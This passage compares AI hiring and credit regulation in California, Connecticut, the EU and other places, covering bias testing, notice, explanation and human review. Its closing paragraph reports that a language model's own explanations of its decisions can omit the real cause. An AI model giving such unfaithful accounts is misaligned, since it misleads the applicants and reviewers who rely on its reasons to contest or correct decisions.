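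California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, don't require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool and how well. The state's privacy rules apply to larger businesses and cover tools that replace, or substantially replace, human decisions. From January 2027, these businesses must notify people before using such a tool, give an explanation on request, and let people opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

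Connecticut's 2026 law also allows bias testing to be considered as evidence but doesn't require it. Employers must disclose the tool's name and purpose, the personal data it uses and where the data came from. Legislators removed an earlier requirement to give the main reasons for a rejection. Only the state attorney general can enforce the notice rules, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Applicants can still bring discrimination claims, and employers can't use the software as a defence.

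The European Union's AI Act is broader than any of these. It classes most AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must manage risks, test the systems, examine their data for possible bias and design them so people can oversee them. Employers must tell applicants about the system, and people can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that seriously affects them.

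These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

| Law | Testing for bias | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly outside audit, with published ratios | Yes | No | No | July 2023 |
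| EU AI Act | Yes, by the provider | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes, as oversight of the system | December 2027 |
| Illinois | Not required | Yes, but details undecided | No | No | January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes | January 2027 |
| California, employment rules | Not required, but counts as evidence | No | No | No | October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Risk assessment, but no bias audit | Yes | Yes, on request | In some cases, as an alternative to opting out | January 2027 |
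| Connecticut | Not required, but may count as evidence | Yes | No | No | October 2027 |

Among these places, only New York City requires an outside audit with published results for hiring tools. Under the EU Act, the provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance, so auditor independence is a bigger problem there. But the EU has done more about missing data. Its 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should make it easier to compare results by race or disability, which European privacy law otherwise restricts.

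Rights to an explanation and to human review could help an applicant harmed by an error that a group average doesn't reveal, such as a misread résumé. How much they help depends on how companies carry them out. An employer could answer a request for reasons by passing on the language model's own explanation, but experiments have shown that such explanations can leave out the real cause. The applicant would learn more from the criteria, the qualifications the software extracted, the score and the cut-off. A reviewer would need the same records and the authority to change the result.
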